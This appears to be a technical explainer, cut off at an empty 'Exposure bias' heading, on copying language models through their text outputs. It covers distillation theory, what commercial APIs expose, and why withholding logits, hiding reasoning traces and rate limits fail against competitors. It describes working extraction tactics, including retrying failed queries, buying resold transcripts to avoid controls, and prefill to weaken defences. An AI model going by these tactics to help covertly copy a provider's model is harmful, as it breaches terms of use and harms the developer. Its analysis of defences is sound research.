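# Copying a language model from its text outputs, and why logit-based defences do not stop it

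## Language models, distillation and what an interface reveals

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most developers distil a model because students are usually smaller than their teachers, so they answer faster and cost less to run. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini in its *Changelog* as a "distilled reasoning model" for voice applications. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, lists other ordinary uses, such as models small enough to run on a phone or a version of a flagship model for the life sciences.

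A customer who pays for access to a language model can train a competing model on the text it returns. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covert copying of this kind, which often breaks the developer's terms of use, and "authorized distillation" for work inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence. These terms come from an interested party, since the Forum's members sell the models. The dispute is about permission, because the technique can be identical in both cases, down to the prompts and the training code. The Forum concedes that each copying method it lists also has benign uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

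### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network takes the text so far and computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

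pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 5 |
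|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.402 |
| salty | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.329 |
| cold | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.269 |

A decoding procedure then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "hot". Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number up to 0.665 gives "hot", one from there to 0.910 gives "salty", and anything higher gives "cold", so a draw of 0.81 gives "salty". The program appends that token to the text, and the network computes new logits for the next position. A third procedure, beam search, keeps several partial sentences at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

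Someone who receives only the text "The soup was too salty" sees which word the model chose, but not that "hot" was more likely or that "cold" had a 9% probability.

### Soft labels, hard labels and the training loss

A soft label is the teacher's full probability vector, which is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) in the example. A hard label is only the token or class the teacher chose, here "salty". A student can train on either as its target, using the same formula.

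That formula is cross-entropy. Write q for the target distribution and p for the student's distribution over the same tokens:

H(q, p) = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of the student's token probabilities, weighted by the target's probabilities. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower it. If the student gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its cross-entropy against the soft label is about 0.90 (with natural logarithms). Against the hard label "salty", q is 1 for that token and 0 for the others, so the sum has only one nonzero term, −log 0.3, or about 1.20.

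Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ q(k) log [q(k) / p(k)] = H(q, p) − H(q)

The last term, H(q), is the target's entropy, the surprise that would remain even if the student matched the target perfectly. In the example it is about 0.83, which leaves a KL divergence of about 0.07. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since H(q) does not depend on the student, training that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, and papers on distillation use the two interchangeably.

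### Distillation on probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation on soft labels and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with showing earlier that a single small model can learn what a large group of models has learned. They wanted smaller models because the ones that scored best were too slow and expensive to serve to many users.

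Hinton and colleagues argued that the relative probabilities a network gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A hard label omits this information. When the network is very confident, these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of the teacher's softmax to spread probability more evenly across the classes. They trained the student at the same high temperature and set it back to 1 for use. Where they also knew the correct answers, they added a second cross-entropy term on those, usually with a much smaller weight.

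"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had no regularisation (the usual measures against overfitting), while the large network had several forms of it.

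Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about the digit was the probability the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. After they corrected one parameter that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They tuned that correction on the test set, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, but adjusting a single number could not have taught the student the shape of a 3.

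"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows that when the temperature is high compared with the logits, and each model's logits average zero, matching soft labels amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. Caruana's group had already trained on logits directly. Logits and probabilities are therefore nearly interchangeable as training material, so a provider that wants to withhold one has to withhold the other.

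Hinton and colleagues also proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than as its parameter values, which is how people tend to see it. A quite different network can learn the same mapping. A company that sells a model's outputs is therefore selling samples of the mapping, even if it keeps the parameters secret.

### Distillation on text

A classifier gives one answer per input, but a language model gives a long sequence of them. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used machine translation to work out what distillation should mean for sequences.

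The direct extension is word-level distillation. At every position in a sentence the student matches the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the person training it needs a soft label for every token. Kim and Rush wanted the student to imitate the teacher's behaviour over complete sentences instead. They wrote the loss as

L = −Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where s is the source sentence, t runs over every possible translation, and q and p are the probabilities that teacher and student give to that translation as a whole. Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. So they replaced the teacher's entire distribution with one sentence, the best translation that beam search could find. The loss then shrinks to −log p(ŷ | s), with ŷ for that sentence, and this is the ordinary loss for training a translation model on a text.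 The recipe has three steps:

1. Train a teacher.
2. Run the teacher over the training inputs and keep what it writes.
3. Train the student on those outputs as if they were human translations.

The third step uses no logits and no probabilities from the teacher.

Kim and Rush found that a student trained only on its teacher's finished sentences could do as well as one trained on the teacher's probabilities for every word. The first method, sequence-level distillation, beat the second, word-level distillation, on English-to-German translation and roughly equalled it on Thai-to-English. They acknowledged that replacing the teacher's full distribution with its single best sentence looks crude. That sentence carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English measurements and 2.3% in Thai–English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little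 loss of quality. It also beat a comparable model trained without distillation by 4.2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, when both used greedy decoding, and by 1.7 points when both used beam search.

Kim and Rush owned their teacher model, though, so they could run beam search, which uses the model's probabilities at every step. An outside customer cannot do this and receives only the model's response, typically a random sample. Kim and Rush noted in passing that samples from the teacher would also estimate their loss, so a student model can be trained on text without access to the teacher's probabilities.

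The recipe has hardly changed for large language models. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as collecting prompts, having the teacher answer them, and fine-tuning the student on the resulting pairs. Fine-tuning further trains a model that can already read and write, so the student does not have to learn language from the teacher's answers. Training on prompts and written responses alone is called text-only distillation, and its standard form is sequence-level distillation.

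### Reasoning traces

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes a model that restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. The trace consists of tokens like any other output, and according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In OpenAI's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can read only the other 162.

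A student model learns more from a reasoning trace than from the final answer alone, because the trace also shows how to break a hard problem down. Libon and colleagues call traces an especially rich training signal for this reason. Traces are also the output that providers have made the most visible effort to hide.

### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

Developers use a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send a prompt and receive a response. Besides the final text, the response can include a reasoning trace, in full or in summary; tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to run a search or execute code; and token probabilities, which providers report as logarithms called "logprobs". Three major providers currently expose the following.

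| Output | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full reasoning trace | No | No | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | On request | On request | Optional |
| Token probabilities | None through its OpenAI-compatible interface | On some models, with reasoning switched off | None in the Gemini 3 series |

Full traces used to be easier to get. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its whole trace, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On its recent models, Anthropic omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it, and a different model writes the summary, so its wording is not the teacher's own. The customer still receives the full trace in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back on the next turn of a conversation. OpenAI and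 Google have similar arrangements. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature on every reasoning step, with an optional summary beside it. These limits apply to models the companies host themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who run its downloadable gpt-oss models can pass the raw trace on to their users.

Libon and colleagues recall that token probabilities were also widely available early on, until many providers restricted them over the risk that outsiders would extract parts of the model. OpenAI still lists them among the optional outputs of its API, but its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, does not support them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability setting whenever a model reasons. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot switch reasoning off, so they never return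 probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them when reasoning is off.

Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page marks the log-probability field in the reply as "Always empty". The evidence for Google is thinner and comes from a thread on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A developer, J_Kvt, asked why log probabilities had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but no longer did on the newer models. The one-line answer was that this was intended and the 3.x models no longer return them.

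The final text and tool calls remain visible, and a provider can hardly hide them. The text is the product, and when a tool runs on the customer's side, the customer's software has to read the call to carry it out.

Providers have also removed much of the customer's control over sampling. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores both settings, according to a blog post by Schmalbach that cites Google's migration guide. On Claude models from version 4.7 onward, Anthropic rejects temperatures below 1, caps higher values at 1, and allows only a top_p of 0.99. Customers therefore cannot request greedy decoding from these Claude models, but the samples they get follow the model's softmax probabilities almost exactly.

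## What a text-only competitor can see, ask and spend

Whether a defence against copying works depends on who is copying. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows, can access and can afford, and of what the defender controls. The adversary here is a company that wants a model about as capable as the teacher and trains its own on the teacher's text outputs. It has no access to the teacher's weights (parameters), training data or logits.

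The company also gets its material without breaking in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who got theirs by manipulating exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or having direct access to stored conversations.

### Theft through a prediction interface

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave the early statement of this problem. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML then let customers train small models in the cloud and query them over the internet. The interfaces returned a class label together with a precise confidence value, and for some models that was enough to work out the parameters. A logistic regression with d input features computes its confidence as

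p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is the input, w holds one weight per feature and β is a constant. Rearranging gives log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and p, so each query yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries almost always suffice to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that they had trained there themselves as a stand-in victim. It took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

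They then tried the obvious countermeasure, withholding the scores and returning only labels. Their attacks still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. A large language model has far too many parameters to solve for from its text, so a text-only competitor trains a student model instead. The 2016 query counts do not apply to this kind of training.

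### What counts as a successful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes goals that people tend to group together as "stealing". Here, O(x) is the teacher's answer to input x, Ô(x) is the copy's answer, and y is the correct answer.

| Goal | What the copier tries to achieve |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Ô(x) = y as often as possible on the task |
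| Fidelity | Ô(x) = O(x) as often as possible on chosen inputs, including where O(x) is wrong |
| Functional equivalence | Ô(x) = O(x) on every possible input |

Suppose a teacher answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and a student answers 92. If they never miss the same question, they disagree on 18. The student is more accurate than the teacher, but its fidelity is only 82%.

Functional equivalence is the hardest of these goals. Jagielski and colleagues proved that achieving it takes on the order of pᵏ queries for some two-layer networks of width 3k, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit image pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries for a network 30 units wide. They designed those networks to be hard to copy. They also recovered the weights of ordinary two-layer networks directly, but that attack needed raw logits at 64-bit precision,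 which a text-only competitor never receives.

Fidelity is also hard to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing. Even when a copy started from the same initial values as the original and was trained on the same data in the same order, so that only small variations in the hardware's calculations remained, the two agreed on just 93.7% of test images. For a language model, fidelity also needs a new definition, because a teacher that samples its words will often give different responses to the same prompt.

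A commercial competitor can usually ignore both problems. Its customers want working code and correct sums, and they won't pay extra for a model that also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy the easiest of the goals because the copy doesn't have to match those mistakes. Fidelity matters more to an adversary they describe as doing reconnaissance, who wants a copy to practise attacks on before attacking the original. A competitor might also care somewhat about fidelity, for instance if it wants customers' existing software to work unchanged with the new model.

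Low agreement between student and teacher is therefore poor evidence that a defence has worked. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a better criterion in *DOGe*, which proposes a text-altering defence. The defended teacher must stay within a small tolerance of its original performance, while a student trained on its text must do far worse than it would have if trained on the undefended teacher's text. They ask for this to hold for any student architecture, which is demanding because the provider does not choose the student.

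### What each side knows

Jagielski and colleagues advise assuming that the adversary understands the task as well as the teacher's designers do. An AI company trying to catch up with a rival plausibly does, and it has its own base model, test sets and engineers. It does not need to know the teacher's architecture or training data. In their largest experiment, they simulated an adversary who held 1.3 million public images and queried a classifier trained on a billion private ones. The copies beat the same networks trained on the public images' own labels. That adversary received confidence scores, so the experiment supports the claim that a copier can do without this knowledge, but it did not test how well text alone would work.

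The provider sets prices, quotas and account rules, and decides which outputs and settings the interface offers. It sees the prompts, responses, usage volume and payment details, but may not know who is behind an account. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who pass their customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic over its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so there is less to notice in any one place.

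The provider sees even less of what a competitor does with the text after receiving it. In a February 2026 memorandum quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies had moved to pipelines combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences. A competitor can do the cleaning and training on its own computers, so the provider never learns which responses the competitor discarded, what size of student model it trained, or whether it trained one at all.

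Li and colleagues model the situation as a leader–follower game in which the provider first fixes how the teacher model generates text, and the competitor then picks the best training method it can find for that text. A provider that tests its defence against one student model and one training method has therefore covered only one of the competitor's possible responses.

### Queries, prompts and the interface

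Libon and colleagues propose specifying the competitor as a triple (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the competitor can make to the teacher. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has. P is the interface profile, which describes what it can send and what comes back. Earlier work tended to combine Q and D into one number. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary a single query budget, B.

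Suppose a competitor has 5,000 mathematics problems with known answers and can make 10,000 calls to the teacher. It can check each response and ask again when one is wrong. For simplicity, assume the teacher solves any problem 70% of the time, independently on each attempt.

| Calls (Q) | Prompts (D) | Strategy | Problems with a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Ask each once | 3,500 |
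| 10,000 | 5,000 | Ask again after each failure | Nearly 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Ask each once | 7,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | Ask half of them once | 3,500 |

The two middle competitors can make the same number of calls but get different training sets. One uses about 7,100 calls to get a correct solution to almost every problem it owns, leaving 2,900 for alternative solutions. The other gets more variety but has to discard 3,000 wrong responses. The competitor in the last row has more prompts than calls, so it has to choose which problems to ask about.

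Suppose the provider deploys a defence that lowers the teacher's success rate to 50%. In the first row, the number of correct responses falls from 3,500 to 2,500, and the defence looks strong. The competitor in the second row still gets a correct response to nearly all 5,000 problems, but uses up its 10,000 calls. An evaluation that allows one call per prompt can't detect this, and according to Libon and colleagues, nearly every published evaluation of such defences has allowed exactly one.

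Retrying helps less on real problems than on these, because a teacher that fails on a hard problem will probably fail on it again. It also helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or code, and less with essays. Still, Libon and colleagues found in their tests that extra calls recovered most of what a defence had taken away, at least at its milder settings.

More calls cost money and attract attention, while more prompts take work because good ones are hard to write in bulk. The amount of work varies greatly between companies, because one with a popular chatbot gets new prompts from its users every day for free. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on the replies.

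Libon and colleagues count only calls and prompts as costs to the competitor. They treat filtering, cleaning and training as free because the provider controls access to the API but not anyone's local computing. This is sensible for testing a defence, since it stops the tester from assuming an opponent who makes little effort, but it is a poor guide to the competitor's total costs. The Frontier Model Forum says the student model's capability depends on the computing power available for training as well as the number of outputs collected. The cost of a call also varies, because responses differ so much in length.

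The interface profile has three stages:

- **Inputs:** the prompt, and possibly a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), sampling settings, earlier turns, or a prefill, meaning opening words that the customer writes for the model's response.
- **Processing by the provider:** filters, length limits, and summaries that replace the reasoning trace.
- **Outputs:** the text, and possibly token probabilities and tool calls.

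A profile describes one provider's interface at one date. For example, DeepSeek's API accepts a prefill, but Anthropic's has not accepted one since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues found that a single prefilled word further weakened the defence they tested, so a provider that offers prefill cannot judge whether its own model is safe from a result obtained without it.

### Text that somebody else requested

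A competitor that queries actively sends its own prompts, so it chooses the subjects, repeats questions and adjusts whatever settings P allows. Other competitors observe passively, by collecting text that the teacher has already written for someone else. This text comes from conversations that users post publicly or share with colleagues, and from logs that intermediaries keep. Anthropic's September report says that SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, after third-party applications and routing services recorded their users' exchanges with Claude and sold them.

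Libon and colleagues built their triple for active querying, so it needs some adjustment for the passive competitor. Q is zero because this competitor makes no calls. D is the number of distinct prompts in the collection, and the number of responses to each is however many the original users requested. The competitor cannot retry a failure or steer the collection towards the skills its student lacks. It also has to trust the seller about which model wrote the text.

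A competitor that only collects existing transcripts avoids most of the provider's controls. It makes no calls and has no account, so it is unaffected by rate limits, quotas, bans, identity checks and classifiers that search incoming prompts for signs of extraction. It need not have accepted the provider's terms of use. These controls may work well against active querying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence, that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. But limiting new calls does not affect transcripts that somebody has already archived. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) draws the same contrast, suggesting that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop while the purchase of third-party conversations remains hard to stop.

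Changes to the interface also don't affect text that customers have already saved. Any full reasoning traces they kept while Claude still returned them can still be shared. Only measures that act on the text before it leaves the provider, such as summarising a trace or altering the wording, remain in effect when the text is passed on.

The provider has some influence over the supply of resold text, because resellers must call its model to obtain it. Anthropic looks for irregular account activity that suggests a proxy service, and can demand proof of identity. But a reseller's traffic may come from real people doing ordinary work, in which case the prompts do little to identify it. Some companies both resell access and collect the text. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges. The users of such a service write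 the prompts and may pay for the calls, while the company keeps the text.

### Compared with someone who has more access

Jagielski and colleagues rank an adversary's access from the most likely label alone, through some or all of the scores, up to raw logits. They expect an adversary with more access to be more effective. A text-only competitor is at the bottom of that scale, or slightly below it, since a sampled word need not be the most likely one. In the earlier example, where the teacher continued "The soup was too" with "salty", the differences are as follows.

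| | Text only | Text and token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns about the next word | "salty" | "salty", and the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, or the largest few of them | All the probabilities and logits, and the network's internal activations |
| Can train a student on soft labels | No | Yes, for the tokens reported | Yes |
| Needs the provider for each new response | Yes, or someone else's transcript | Yes, or a transcript that includes the scores | No |
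| What the provider can still restrict | Calls, settings and the text itself | The same, and the scores | Nothing technical |

Someone with the weights can copy the file and immediately has a functionally equivalent model. They can also run it without quotas or continue training it directly. Customers who download an open model get the weights legitimately, while getting a closed model's weights would take a break-in or an insider. Keeping the weights secret does not help limit what people learn from the model's text, or vice versa.

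Removing token probabilities from an API eliminates the middle column. A competitor in that column moves one column to the left, losing the three probabilities but keeping the word "salty". If it can call the teacher again with the same prompt, it can count how often "hot" and "cold" appear instead. Each repeated call uses one unit of Q and none of D.

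## How sampled text replaces the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher moves a student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so a competitor rarely needs to estimate the withheld probabilities by counting repeated responses. The average update is the same as in training on the full probability vectors, though individual updates are noisier.

### Why fine-tuning on samples works

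Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. Write q(y | x) for the probability that the teacher writes y, and p(y | x) for the student's probability of writing it. The KL divergence from teacher to student splits into two sums over all possible responses:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x) − Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

The first sum contains only the teacher, so training the student cannot change it. Lowering the divergence therefore means raising the second sum, which is an average of the student's log-probabilities, weighted by how often the teacher writes each response:

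minimising KL(q‖p) = maximising the average of log p(y | x) over responses y drawn from the teacher

Kim and Rush could not compute this sum, but it is an average over the teacher's responses, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Averaging the student's log-probabilities for responses the teacher has written gives an estimate that is correct in expectation, however few responses there are. Each API call supplies one such response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and standard fine-tuning software maximises this sum.

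Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) state the equivalence in this form in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) similarly describes supervised fine-tuning as distillation with sampled tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The train was", and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to "late", "full" and "empty" as the next word, while the student currently assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for both cross-entropy and KL divergence, the gradient on each of the student's logits is the student's probability for that word minus the target's.

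| Training target | How often | Gradient on "late" | On "full" | On "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Always | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Hard label "late" | 60% | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Hard label "full" | 30% | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Hard label "empty" | 10% | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Weighted average of the hard labels | | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. The soft label slightly raises the logit for "late" and lowers the one for "empty". The hard labels cause much larger changes, some of them in the wrong direction. One time in ten, the label is "empty", and the logit for "empty" rises sharply even though the student already gives that word too much probability. The average of these changes, weighted by how often each label occurs, equals the change from the soft label. Anshumann and colleagues prove more generally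 that replacing the teacher's distribution with any unbiased sample of it leaves the expected gradient on the logits unchanged.

### The cost of the noise

Estimating the 0.6 by counting has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) after n samples. That is about 0.015 after 1,000 samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,400. Rare words need more samples. A word with a probability of 0.001 never appears in 37% of runs of 1,000 samples, and estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000. These sample counts are for one position in one text, so a competitor that tried to rebuild the teacher's probabilities position by position would exhaust any realistic query budget.

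A student uses the same parameters to predict the next word in every context, so a sample from one context can also improve its predictions in similar ones. Suppose 2,400 different prompts each lead to a point where the teacher gives some word a probability of 0.6, and the student makes the same prediction at all of them. One sample from each point then gives the student as precise an estimate as 2,400 samples from a single point would. Real contexts differ, and the student also has to learn how the probabilities vary between them, so it needs more samples in practice.

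The law of total variance makes the trade-off more exact. Take n contexts (a prompt and the text so far) and sample m next tokens in each. The variance of the estimated loss is then

A / n + B / (n × m)

where A measures how much the loss differs between contexts and B how much it differs between tokens sampled in the same context. Full probabilities remove B and leave A. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with this observation for classifiers: training on the true class probabilities has lower variance than training on single labels. If the competitor can afford only a fixed number of samples, n × m, the formula is smallest when m is 1. Another sample from an old context reduces only the B term, while a sample from a new context reduces both. By the same formula, the missing probabilities cost the competitor extra data, by a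 factor of (A + B) / A when it samples once per context. Repeated calls remain useful for other reasons, such as replacing wrong answers or making up for a shortage of prompts.

Language models already learn probabilities this way from human writing, where a long passage rarely occurs twice and each occurrence shows only one next word. Anshumann and colleagues trained small models on web text without a teacher and found them almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of around 1%. Words that a model gave a 60% probability, for example, turned up about 60% of the time.

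### Greedy, truncated and reheated text

The derivation assumes that the teacher samples at temperature 1 and can choose any token. Under other settings, the student learns the distribution the sampler used.

| Teacher's setting | "late" | "full" | "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
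| Temperature 1, top_p of 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature distorts the probabilities in a way that can be reversed. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so taking square roots and rescaling again recovers the originals. Truncation destroys information because it removes some options entirely. With a top_p of 0.8, "empty" never appears, so the student learns to give it a probability of zero and raises the other two probabilities to fill the gap.

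Anshumann and colleagues measured the harm from a similar bias by training students on only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens at each position. Calibration error rose to 4.7%, against 0.7% with the full distribution, and the students predicted text worse than a model trained without a teacher. Keeping only 12 tokens is a more severe cut than the top_p of 0.99 on recent Claude models, which removes at most the last 1% of probability and inflates the rest by about 1%. Text from these models therefore comes close to meeting the derivation's conditions.

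Greedy text shows only the teacher's most likely token at each step, so the student cannot learn how much probability the teacher gave it. This hardly matters for many tasks. Kim and Rush's student models learned to translate well from one best translation per sentence. *Heirloom* (2026), a method for moving a phone's personalised model to a new base model, also trains on greedy text when the output is short, such as a headline. A competitor that wants correct answers may even prefer the sharper distribution that a student learns from greedy text.

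If the competitor keeps only the responses that pass a check, its student instead learns the teacher's distribution among correct responses, which is better training material than the teacher's average output. Hiding the reasoning trace does not bias the sample of final answers, because each visible answer is still sampled from the teacher's distribution of answers to that prompt.

### Text and logits compared on the same student

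Wang and colleagues caution that the equivalence applies to unlimited data. With finite data and a student of limited capacity, hard and soft labels can still produce different models.

The most direct evidence on sampling comes from Anshumann and colleagues, who wanted to avoid storing a teacher's full probabilities. Storing them for a trillion tokens of training text with Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes. Instead, they drew 50 tokens from the teacher at each position and stored only which ones came up and how often, which left about 12 distinct tokens per position.

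They then trained a student of 300 million parameters from a teacher of 3 billion. The student's language-modelling loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, was 2.75, the same as with the full probabilities. A model trained on the web text alone reached 2.81. With an average of 2.4 distinct tokens per position, the loss was 2.77, which keeps about two-thirds of the improvement over training on web text alone. The gradients from 12 sampled tokens were within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradients, while those from the exact probabilities of the 12 most likely tokens were 58 degrees off.

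So students learned better from unbiased samples than from exact scores for a biased selection of tokens. But these students had 50 draws at each position, while a text-only competitor sees one. Anshumann and colleagues also sampled at positions in existing web text rather than in the teacher's own responses. The experiment supports the claim that sampling introduces no systematic error, but it doesn't measure how much worse a student learns from a single draw.

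*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the competitor's situation, though it measures memorisation, which is narrower than skill. It compares a student trained on text the teacher generated with one trained on the teacher's full probabilities, using the same teacher and dataset. Each student memorised 0.07% of the training examples, against 0.17% for the baseline model. About 70% of the examples the text-trained student memorised were also memorised by the other student. The text-trained student was more likely to memorise difficult examples.

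Wang and colleagues found that a mixture of hard and soft labels trained students better than soft labels alone across seven teacher–student pairs. They explain this by dividing a response into "bridges", where the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and "gardens", where several tokens would do, such as "great" or "excellent". Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's chosen token, which helps on bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. If they are right, withholding probabilities should reduce the variety of expression in a competitor's model more than its accuracy in arithmetic.

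Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that at first looks much worse for text. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, and measured average accuracy over four sets of competition problems. The teacher scored 56.5%.

| How the student trained | What it received from the teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
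| No distillation | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | Text | 17.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Logits | 32.8% |
| ExOPD, an extended version of it | Logits | 35.3% |
| ROPD, Hong and colleagues' method | Text | 45.9% |

Fine-tuning on text gained 1.7 points and the standard logit method gained 17.2. This gap can't be attributed to the logits alone, because the logit method is also on-policy, meaning that the student trains on its own responses, whereas fine-tuning uses the teacher's. ROPD is on-policy too but receives only text, and it beat both logit methods.

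In ROPD, the teacher model compares four of its own solutions with the student's attempts, writes a weighted list of criteria, and marks each attempt against the list. The marks serve as the student's reward. Hong and colleagues also tested how well different signals separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The marks scored 0.90 and the teacher's log-likelihood for the student's solution scored 0.35, so the signal that providers hide was a poor guide to correctness here. But ROPD needs the teacher throughout training to mark new attempts, so a competitor working from an archive of transcripts can't use the same teacher this way.

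Training on text also works when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, as models from different companies usually do. The student re-splits the teacher's words into its own tokens, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires both models to use the same ones. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers typically offer neither their probabilities nor a shared tokenizer.

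### Exposure bias

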